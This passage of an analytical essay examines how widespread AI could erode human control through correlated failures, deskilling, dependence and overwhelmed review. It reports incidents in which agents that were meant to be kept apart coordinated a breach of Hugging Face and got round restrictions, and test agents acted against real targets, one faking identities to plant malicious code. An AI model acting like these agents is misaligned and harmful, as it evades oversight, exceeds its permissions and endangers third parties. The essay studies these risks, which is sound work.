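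The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of agents. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, while 1,000 can form almost 500,000. Most of those pairs may never interact, but testing agents one at a time doesn't test any of the pairs that do.

Hammond and colleagues show how errors can build up along a chain. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite they tested how many factual questions the model could answer from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to below 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. They used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, so current models would probably lose less. Even a small loss at each step can become large if a text passes through enough systems and nobody goes back to the original.

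Errors can also spread from one agent to others. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment with up to a million simulated agents in which one manipulated image, given to a single agent, spread through routine exchanges until it had compromised the whole network. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents, so a larger network gives people hardly any more time to react. If the affected group doubles at every step, for example, it reaches a million agents in 20 steps and a billion in 30.

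Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a few underlying models, because the most advanced ones are so expensive to develop. Cheaper competitors have begun to appear, but even competing models could be alike, because developers train them on overlapping data and sometimes on the output of other models. The remedies Hammond and colleagues suggest include using a greater variety of models, watching for agents that behave alike, and releasing updates gradually. A gradual release means fewer systems have a new flaw by the time someone notices it.

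### Agents in the tests of 2026

Several of these mechanisms seem to have operated when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two employees of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from another safety group, Redwood Research, describes the incident. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It also reports that about 700 of them eventually took part in the attack, and that one agent issued roughly a tenth of the assignments that agents gave one another.

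The agents may also have had a shared reason to misbehave. A security adviser quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* says that researchers had set them about 200 impossible tasks, and that the agents got round the restrictions instead of giving up. The 700 agents did not go wrong independently, because they were taking the same test and recruited one another.

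In the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran one cybersecurity test 122 times with seven models. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that in ten of these runs an agent acted against real targets outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented several online identities to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code.

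Ten of the 122 runs, about 8 per cent, produced an incident. At that rate, a dozen independent runs would have a better than even chance of producing at least one. But AISI's runs were not independent, because one agent left login details behind that agents in later runs found and used.

The rate is also weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given its agents live internet access and switched off their classifiers, the filters meant to block misuse. OpenAI had also reduced the safeguards in its test. A single clear case in such a test is enough to show what agents can do, and what they may do without instructions, once their safeguards fail or an attacker gets past them. But the tests cannot show how often an agent with working safeguards would do the same while processing tax returns, especially as the tested agents' task was to break into computer systems.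 AISI is also unsure how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

People limited the damage in AISI's case. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The results still matter even though the filters were off. If all of a company's agents rely on the same filter, anyone who gets around it can do so on every agent, and the tests give some idea of what might follow.

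### Many moderate harms

A common-cause failure is sudden, but *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a slower route to disaster in which no single failure is very large. In this "accumulative" account, harms to economies, political institutions and public trust build up, each making the next one worse, until society is too weak to survive a shock that a healthier one would have survived. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with the usual "decisive" account, in which a superintelligent machine causes a sudden catastrophe.

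Her example is set in 2040. Fake news stories and images have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals exploit household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash and riots begin. People no longer believe the authorities, so restoring order is harder than it would have been 20 years earlier, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

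In a toy model of this scenario, with invented numbers, a society starts with 100 points of resilience and survives any shock smaller than its current total. Each year, harms from AI remove six points and repairs restore four. After 25 years the society has 50 points left, and a shock of 60, which it would once have survived, destroys it. But if people notice the decline after ten years and raise repairs to six points a year, resilience stays at 80 and the society survives the same shock. Survival depends on whether repairs keep pace with harm, and the number of AI systems is only one influence on that.

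Jedlička objects that the public in Kasirzadeh's scenario doesn't resist and that feedback always makes things worse. The second objection is slightly unfair, since Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, but she does assume an overall trend towards fragility. Public reactions will not always help, however. Jedlička himself gives the example of a bank run, in which customers who wrongly expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail.

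Kasirzadeh replies to two other objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread quickly, but societies also recovered from it. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh considers this complexity an advantage because it is realistic and shows where monitoring is needed. But a theory that allows more interactions is easier to fit to almost any course of events.

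Kasirzadeh accepts that the evidence is incomplete. Researchers would have to test models of these feedbacks against historical data and in controlled experiments, and nobody yet knows which warning signs would show that a threshold was near. Researchers could start by measuring recovery times. If hospitals, banks and power companies took longer to recover from comparable outages as they adopted more AI, and if the heaviest users slowed down most, her hypothesis would gain real support. It would look much weaker if recovery stayed as quick through several large shocks. A rise in reported AI incidents would be weak evidence, because wider use or better reporting could also cause it. The absence of a collapse would be weak evidence too, since the hypothesis predicts a long period without one.

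### The example of aviation

Aviation is the best-known case of a dangerous technology that became safer as it spread. Airlines now operate many times more flights than in the 1960s, yet they have fewer fatal accidents a year. In the formula, *p* fell faster than *N* grew. Growth helped, because more flights gave airlines more experience to learn from and more money for safety.

Uniformity also helped. When investigators find a fault in one aircraft, the manufacturer can correct it in every aircraft of that type. AI developers can do this faster by updating a model that thousands of offices use. A shared flaw is dangerous until someone finds it, but then it is easier to fix than a thousand different flaws.

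Several conditions that made this learning possible are missing or weak in AI. An AI error such as a wrong tax assessment may never come to light, whereas a plane crash is impossible to overlook. Official investigators routinely examine crashes and publish the causes, but AI has few standing arrangements of this kind. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack was similar, but it was a brief investigation by three people. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so its safety record remains informative. AI companies replace their models within months, and an old model's record may be a poor guide to the new one. Unlike aircraft, AI systems can also pass faults to one another while operating and leave login details for the next system to use.

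Defensive systems multiply too, and they could lower *p*. Suppose a monitoring system catches nine in ten failures before they do damage. If the failures it misses are unrelated to their causes, *pN* falls from one to 0.1, and the chance of at least one harmful failure drops from 63 to about 10 per cent. But a monitor that runs on the same model as the systems it watches may miss exactly the failures caused by their shared flaw. Goel and colleagues' results make this a practical concern. In AISI's test, it was people who refused the malicious code and contained the incident.

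Aviation has also had common-cause failures. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months of each other after the same flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Regulators around the world grounded the whole fleet. Airlines cancelled many flights, but they could keep operating because they had other types of aircraft and pilots who knew how to fly them. A government that discovered a similar flaw in the AI model used by its tax offices, hospitals and courts could shut it down only if those institutions had another way to do their work.

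## When use becomes dependence

A hospital's ability to switch off a faulty AI system has less to do with how much it uses the system than with what it has given up since installing it. A hospital *uses* AI when its staff work with it. It *relies* on AI when it plans on having it, for instance by leaving a post vacant because the software can handle the work. It *depends* on AI to the extent that losing the software at short notice would leave work undone until the hospital found another way to do it. The second half of premise 2 is that use tends to turn into dependence as AI spreads.

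### Measuring dependence

Dependence has two parts, the work that would go undone each day and the time needed to restore the capacity to do it. If the daily shortfall stays the same until capacity returns, then

dependence = daily shortfall × days needed to restore capacity.

Suppose ten people at a clinic read 100 scans a day, ten each. The clinic buys an AI system that does most of the reading, keeps four of the ten people, and still gets through 100 scans. If it loses the system overnight, the four can read 40 scans a day, and 60 patients a day go without a result. If the clinic needs 120 working days to hire and train six replacements, 7,200 scans go unread in the meantime. If one replacement starts every 20 working days, the daily shortfall shrinks in steps from 60 scans to ten, and the total unread is 4,200.

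Other clinics could use the same system for the same 100 scans and depend on it far less, or far more.

| What the clinic has kept | Scans read per day after withdrawal | Working days to restore capacity | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten readers, who still read every scan | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Four readers, and a rival system it can install in a week | 40 | 5 | 300 |
| Four readers, and trained people it can hire | 40 | 120 | 7,200 |
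| No readers, and a five-year training course | 0 | 1,250 | 125,000 |

A survey of businesses would count all four clinics as users of AI, so adoption figures are a poor guide to dependence. To stay safe, the first clinic pays ten salaries on top of the software, which puts it at a disadvantage against the others.

The time needed to recover also depends on who else is hiring. One clinic may fill six posts in 120 days. But if 1,000 clinics lose the same system at once, they need 6,000 readers, and if medical schools produce 500 a year, the last clinic waits 12 years. A society can therefore depend on AI much more heavily than its institutions would estimate by each looking only at its own position. The rival system in the table would not help much if it had the same flaw.

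The measure is crude because it counts every unread scan equally, although one may show a tumour and another a healthy lung. It also leaves out control, since a clinic could depend heavily on a system that its doctors fully understand.

### Two early statements

*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) is a short story about people who live underground in single rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies food, air, light, music and conversation. The people who serve it have each mastered one part, and nobody understands the whole. When the music develops a fault, a listener complains to the committee in charge of the Mending Apparatus, which repairs the rest of the Machine. The bathwater starts to stink and the artificial fruit goes mouldy, and people get used to both. Then the beds stop appearing, and the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus needs repair. Finally the light and air fail,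 and the inhabitants die in the tunnels.

Some years before the collapse, the authorities abolished the respirators that people needed to visit the surface. Hardly anyone minded, because few wanted to go. People lost their alternative to the Machine while it still worked and the alternative seemed useless. One character says he has met outcasts who live on the surface, so some humans in Forster's story outlive the civilisation.

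The computer scientist Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, drew attention to a different version in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a 2000 essay for *Wired*. He quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Joy condemned the killings but saw some merit in the reasoning. Kaczynski supposes that people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, without deliberately handing over power or losing it in a revolt. In time, the decisions that keep society running become too complex for people to make, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide.

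In Forster's story, people die because the Machine breaks down, whereas Kaczynski's machines keep working and people obey them because they have no alternative. Better maintenance would have helped the people in Forster's story, but it might make Kaczynski's scenario worse, because people who never have to manage without a machine get no practice at it. Both writers assume that people would let their own abilities decline, and that assumption can be tested.

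### What happens to skills

Deskilling can increase both parts of the measure. If the clinic's four remaining readers were out of practice and managed only eight scans each, the daily shortfall would be 68 scans instead of 60. If the people who train newcomers had also lost their skill, the wait for replacements would be longer.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel through a camera. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021. The clinics then used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work before and after they had become used to AI. In the three months before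 the system was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, when working without AI, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. The drop was 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Each of these doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, which makes such a quick loss of skill hard to believe. Romańczyk told reporters that the result surprised him and that he suspected overreliance, according to Fortune (2025). But nobody had randomly assigned the doctors to work with or without AI, and the patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often male. The drop remained after an adjustment for age and sex. Workload may also have played a part, since busier doctors may search less carefully, and the analysis covers 795 procedures from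 the first period and 1,382 from the second, counting those with AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per procedure hardly changed.

A Norwegian trial found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. They counted how often a doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more. (Mori also worked on the Polish study.)

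| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's results after the AI was removed differed significantly from its results at the start. This is reassuring, but less so than one might expect from the number of procedures. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The inexperienced doctors did benefit, but three of the seven performed 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase. Their first and last phases were also 17 months apart on average, and the experience they gained in between could have hidden a loss of skill.

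The two studies may also have measured different things. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, and they may have looked less carefully without it because they knew they would have it again. The Norwegian doctors had lost it permanently. If the Polish doctors were only paying less attention, they might recover within days of losing AI for good, while a lost skill could take months to rebuild. Neither study can distinguish between these explanations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study.

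People can also fail to acquire a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two short tasks that required a Python library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on the library without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. They did not finish the tasks significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

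How people used the assistant seems to have made a large difference. Four participants had it write all the code, finished fastest, and averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. Seven asked it only about concepts and averaged 65 per cent, about the same as the group without AI. Two had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result, and they averaged 86 per cent. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the keener learners may have asked better questions.

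The experiment took about an hour. It does not show whether the programmers would have caught up after a month of using the library, or whether they would ever have needed to. Because it studied learning, it also cannot show that experienced programmers forget what they know. Shen and Tamkin, who did the work at Anthropic, expect a larger effect from agents that write code without waiting for questions, but they did not test any.

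*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is scarce. AI companies can observe millions of people at work, but their records show how people use skills they already have and contain little evidence of whether beginners are learning any. Experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups. A profession could look productive for years while beginners stopped becoming experts. The paper claims only that the available data could not rule this out, not that it is happening.

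Aviation has a much longer record, since autopilots have flown most of the typical airline flight for decades. In a 2014 study by the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even when they seldom practised them. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. The sample was small, and the study did not follow the pilots over time, so it cannot show how good they had once been. But if the pattern is general, it matters for AI, because AI mainly takes over thinking.

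Five years earlier, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and its autopilot disconnected. The crew had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They let the aircraft stall, and all 228 people on board died. A single accident cannot show how much lost practice contributes to risk, and flying has become safer over the same decades, partly because airlines regularly send pilots to simulators to rehearse failures. Few offices that use AI do anything similar.

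### Withdrawals and outages

In 2026 the United States government withdrew an AI system from its staff. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to "immediately cease" using the company's technology, but also announced a six-month phase-out, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. On 6 March the Defense Department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports.

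Some of the affected work was important. Goodwin Procter's *Is Claude A Supply Chain Risk?* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the military uses. Civilian uses were more ordinary. The Department of Commerce used Claude to produce analytical reports, and a national laboratory was testing it as a coding aid. The Department of Health and Human Services had given it to all staff only in December, and its deputy AI chief announced almost immediately that the department would disable it.

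Anthropic sued, and two courts reached different conclusions. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled the government's actions unlawful (FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, 2026). Her ruling still left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its systems by two votes to one. The Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's products altogether, a spokesperson said in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, about eight months after it declared the company a supply chain risk.

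This is evidence against the idea that institutions already cannot give up an AI system once they have put it to serious use. The government had the formal authority to remove Claude, and the military did remove it from work it considered critical. But conditions were favourable, because agencies had months of notice and rival suppliers, and many of their staff had done the same work without Claude a year earlier. They resembled the clinic that could install another system within a week, although switching took them more paperwork. The order also covered only one company's models, so it did not test whether the agencies could manage without AI. The statements and rulings contain no figures for work that agencies delayed or did badly, so the disruption could have been trivial or considerable.

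The phase-out period suggests that officials expected some disruption. If nobody would miss the product, there would be little reason for an order to stop immediately to allow six months. Hegseth, the defence secretary, likewise wanted Anthropic to keep serving the military for up to six months so that the transition would be seamless.

Outages are a harder test because they come without notice. The largest recent one involved ordinary software. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. Delta Air Lines was still cancelling hundreds of flights a day after most of its competitors had recovered. The original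 fault was the same for all of them, so Delta differed mainly in how long it took to restore its operations, including the system that assigned crews to flights.

These cases support a modest version of premise 2. Institutions quickly come to depend on software so much that losing it suddenly harms them. So far they have recovered within days or months, because they still had people who could do the work or repair the software. The argument requires a later stage in which those people are gone. The evidence on skills makes that stage conceivable but does not show that any profession has reached it.

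### Electricity, satellite navigation and decisions

Societies already depend on electricity far more than on any AI system, and they have not lost control of it. When Spain and Portugal lost almost all their power on 28 April 2025, trains stopped, card payments failed and mobile networks went down. Hospitals ran on generators, engineers restarted the grid in stages, and by the next morning nearly everyone had power again. Investigators then worked out what had gone wrong. The disruption was enormous, but the people who ran the grid understood how it worked and knew how to restore it.

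Satellite navigation shows that a society can recover a skill it has let go. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching students to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, then resumed in 2015, partly because an enemy might interfere with satellite signals. It could still draw on textbooks and on officers who remembered the method.

The comparison shows that dependence does not by itself mean a loss of control, but it is weaker as a prediction about AI. When cities replaced candles with electric light, candle-makers lost their trade, but nobody needs to know how to make candles to supervise a power station. A clinic that lets its scan readers go loses the people who could tell whether the AI reads scans correctly. Shen and Tamkin's quiz points to the same problem. The gap was widest in finding errors in code, a skill programmers need to check what an AI system has written.

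Power failures are also obvious, unlike many wrong decisions. Satellite navigation errors fall in between, because a driver may not notice that her receiver shows a false position until she arrives at the wrong place.

Dependence on AI can also affect an institution's aims. A hospital that relies on electricity is still free to decide whom to treat first, but a system that ranks patients has an order of priority built into it. If nobody at the hospital can work out that order, nobody can properly debate or change it, and the hospital depends on the system for judgment as well as labour.

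A critic can reply that people have always depended on decision-makers they could not check. Few patients can judge their surgeon's decisions, but other surgeons can, and medical boards and courts can call on them as experts. Society therefore keeps control of surgery even though most people know little about it. The same arrangement could work for AI if enough independent experts remained, without every chatbot user having to keep up every skill.

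A machine can make decisions and still be under human control. Airliners carry a system that detects impending collisions and tells the pilots to climb or descend, and pilots follow it even if an air traffic controller has told them to do the opposite. They depend on it for a decision they have no time to check. But it makes only one kind of decision, engineers can test it against millions of simulated encounters, and investigators can study the flight data after every near miss. AI-assisted colonoscopy also allows a check, because a laboratory can examine whatever the doctor removes, though not a growth that both the doctor and the AI missed.

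The comparison with electricity therefore fails mainly when the people who could judge a decision are gone and later events do not reveal whether it was right. Tax audits, criminal sentences and public budgets come closer to meeting both conditions than medical scans do. A court that sentences people too harshly may see nothing unusual, whereas a hospital that misreads scans will eventually see patients return with tumours.

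Institutions could measure how dependent they are on AI before an emergency. A clinic could switch its AI off for one unannounced day a month, much as the Polish clinics alternated between days with and without it. It could then record how many scans went unread and how many errors a second reader found. Tax offices and banks could do the same with a sample of their cases. If the shortfall stayed small through ten years of growing use, the second half of premise 2 would be wrong about those institutions. If it grew from year to year, they would find out while they still had some of the people they needed to train the next generation.

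## How control can be lost without being taken

A government keeps the legal power to correct its AI systems or shut them down, however much it depends on them. The first half of premise 3 is that this power becomes harder to use as dependence grows, until the government can no longer use it in practice. People can lose effective control at any of four points: when they need to notice what a system does, judge it, stop it or replace it.

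### A benefits office

Imagine an office that pays disability benefits to 400,000 people. By law a caseworker decides each claim, applicants can appeal, and the minister can suspend any software the office uses. An AI system now assesses the claims and drafts the decisions, and the caseworkers sign them.

After an update, the system starts rejecting people with fluctuating illnesses whenever their latest medical letter describes a good month. The overall rejection rate hardly changes, because the system also approves some claims it used to reject. Each applicant sees only her own case, and nobody at the office notices a pattern.

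One applicant appeals. The appeals officer receives the medical file and a fluent explanation of the decision, written by the AI system that made it. She has never assessed a claim herself, and the people who could have taught her have retired. She cannot judge whether the explanation is sound, so she upholds the decision.

Then a charity collects 300 such cases and shows that something is wrong. The minister wants to *stop* the system, but it also calculates the monthly payments, and without it 400,000 people might be unable to pay their rent. He orders an inquiry and leaves the system running. The inquiry recommends that the office *replace* the system. But the only other supplier trained its product on the office's past decisions, including the wrong ones, and a new department of human assessors would take six years to build.

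The law has not changed. An office that can still notice and judge knows it has a problem and can spend the six years solving it, but an office that can only stop and replace has no reason to do either. Premise 3 therefore depends most on whether people lose the ability to notice and judge.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is meant to protect that ability. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and cannot do. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that the article doesn't clearly specify how much those people have to understand.

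The nearest real case is Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, although it used simple arithmetic instead of AI. The government took welfare recipients' annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and demanded money back from people who had reported different amounts, so anyone with irregular earnings could appear to owe money. Recipients, lawyers and journalists soon noticed the errors, but the government defended the scheme until late 2019, when it conceded in court that one of these debts had no legal basis. It later repaid hundreds of millions of dollars.

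Robodebt is partly reassuring, because people outside the office noticed the fault, judged it and forced the government to stop. But this took about three years, even though the government could have ended the scheme at any time and a lawyer could explain the error in a sentence. An AI system's errors may be much harder to explain.

### Machines that outpace their operators

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that human control over machines could become useless if people understood them too slowly. He rejected the common belief that a machine must remain subject to the people who made it, citing as evidence a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice.

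Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but they may do so only long after it has finished its task, when their criticism comes too late. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he does not sense the position of his limbs. Likewise, being able to switch a machine off is of little use to an operator who does not know that he should.

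A simple formula shows why speed matters:

harm before correction = wrong decisions per day × (days to notice + days to judge + days to stop).

Suppose the benefits office wrongly rejects 20 people a day, and people take 90 days to notice the problem, 60 to judge it and 10 to stop it. By then 3,200 people have lost their benefits. If the office uses faster software to decide ten times as many claims, with the same error rate and the same delays, the number rises to 32,000. To keep it at 3,200, people would have to notice, judge and stop the problem in 16 days instead of 160.

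People can lose control of a machine even if it isn't very fast. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning differ from what the country wants, the machine may win under those rules at the cost of the country's survival. He concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

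Engineers have found ways around the problem of speed. Anti-lock brakes react faster than any driver, and nobody thinks drivers have lost control of their cars as a result. The circuit breakers that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend can stop a system before a person has understood what is happening. Many decisions can also be reversed. A benefits office can pay arrears to someone it wrongly rejected, though this will not undo an eviction. Wiener's argument is strongest where actions are both fast and irreversible, as in war. Elsewhere it depends on whether anyone is measuring what goes wrong, because a circuit breaker reacts only to what it measures.

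### Steering by what can be measured

Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, extends the problem of the wrong purpose to a whole society. Christiano, an American AI safety researcher, thinks that AI catastrophe will probably not take the form people usually imagine, in which a powerful and malicious system takes its makers by surprise. The first half of his essay describes a slow catastrophe instead, in which machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure. (The second half, about systems that seek influence, is closer to a sudden takeover.)

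Developers can train a system by trial and error only if they can score the results. So it is easier to train a system to persuade people than to help them find out what is true, and easier to train it to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime. As the system improves, it raises its score in ways that no longer serve the original purpose. For example, a benefits office might train a system to reduce the number of appeals. The system could do this by making better decisions or by writing rejection letters so discouraging that hardly anyone appeals.

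At first people notice such problems and correct them. The office might add a survey of applicants' satisfaction, and the system would then learn to get satisfied answers. Christiano expects such corrections to work for a while. Eventually, he thinks, people will no longer understand what is happening well enough to correct it, and many systems pursuing simple goals will work against any large reform. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he describes a world where very few humans understand the most important fields. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he says that people would eventually be unable to reverse the changes, partly because they would have no alternative to the systems running things.

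*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether this scenario is likely enough to worry about. It points out that the scenario assumes the gap between easy and hard goals is much larger for machine learning than for people and their institutions. Institutions have this weakness too. Schools teach to the test, and police forces have recorded serious crimes as minor ones to improve their statistics. Parents and journalists often found out, and reforms followed.

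Christiano's scenario therefore requires AI to widen the gap faster than people can close it, but AI could also help them close it. An office could use a separate system to read every complaint in full, which no human staff would have time to do, and report problems that a satisfaction survey misses. Today's language models can also follow an instruction such as "treat applicants fairly", which is hard to turn into a score. But companies still train them partly on which answers people like, and people may like an answer that doesn't serve them well.

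### When output outgrows review

A mid-sized software company provides unusually detailed evidence on whether people can keep up with what AI produces. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set the goal of using AI to double engineers' productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A *pull request* is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before the company merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

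The company reached its target in the tenth month, when about 90 per cent of pull requests carried its label for work done by AI. Pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times. Combining this growth with He and colleagues' figures for the share of changes reviewed gives a rough picture of what happened to every 100 pull requests.

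| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | about 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | about 65 |
| Reviewed by no person | 11 | about 99 |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19 | about 260 |

People commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, roughly in line with the increase in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Output grew faster than careful review, and the number of changes that no person had reviewed rose about ninefold.

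The company let people read much less of its code with no measured harm, which is an important negative result for premise 3. *Reverts*, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. In the two weeks after an AI-labelled change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code. There was also little sign that developers had gamed the target. Splitting work to raise the count would have made changes smaller, but they became larger.

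The falling revert rate could mean that much of the old reviewing was unnecessary, or that the AI reviewers caught the errors that people would have caught. It could also mean that people notice fewer faults, because a developer reverts a change only after someone has noticed a fault. He and colleagues say that their measures do not capture defects, incidents or how easy the code will be to maintain, and they rule out only a sudden drop in quality. They also studied only one company, which had embraced AI and did not limit spending on AI tools. A more informative test would be to plant known faults in some changes each month and count how many the reviewers find.

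Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general relationship as a "capability-control gap":

*G* = *C*(AI) − *C*(control),

where the first term stands for what AI systems can do and the second for people's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. If the first grows faster, the gap widens. They warn that neither quantity has an agreed unit, and that a widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate, because it may have been more than adequate to begin with. At the software company, the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled, but nobody knows how much review the company needed.

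AI developers face the same problem with the code from which they build new models. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each say AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. In leading open-source AI projects, they found more code and fewer human review comments per line. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that he barely looks at raw code any more. A colleague who posts under the name roon said that staff have to ask a second copy of a model to read what the first has produced. These are only two people's remarks, but Bodkin and colleagues plausibly conclude from them that AI may produce too much work for humans to oversee long before that work becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

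### Reviewers who trust the machine

People can also read a machine's work and still fail to judge it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when the evidence contradicts it. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists chose the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, they did so only about 20 per cent of the time. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from about 82 per cent to less than 50 per cent.

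The drop is very large, although the wrong suggestions came with different scans, which may have been harder to rate, and no patient would suffer from a mistake in the experiment. The experienced radiologists' advantage suggests that deskilling would make automation bias worse.

Some of this may be curable. Bodkin and colleagues cite 1996 experiments by Mosier and others, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. They propose that independent auditors select pieces of work at an AI company and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. If they could not, development of that piece would stop until they could. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for auditing AI companies that has this requirement. Such audits would restore judgment without requiring people to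 read every line, but a company that adopted them alone would work more slowly than its rivals.

### What users give up and what they gain

*Who's in Charge?* examines loss of control among individual users. It calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. For instance, someone who wants to save a forest might have an AI assistant write a comment for a public consultation, then submit it even though it does not express her position. Under this definition, losing a skill counts only if the person needs that skill to see the world accurately or to act on her values.

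The study used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations on the website Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. It mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom reveals what a person truly values. Severe potential was rare. The most common kind was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, such as by confirming a delusion, which appeared at a severe level in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of this kind. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software.

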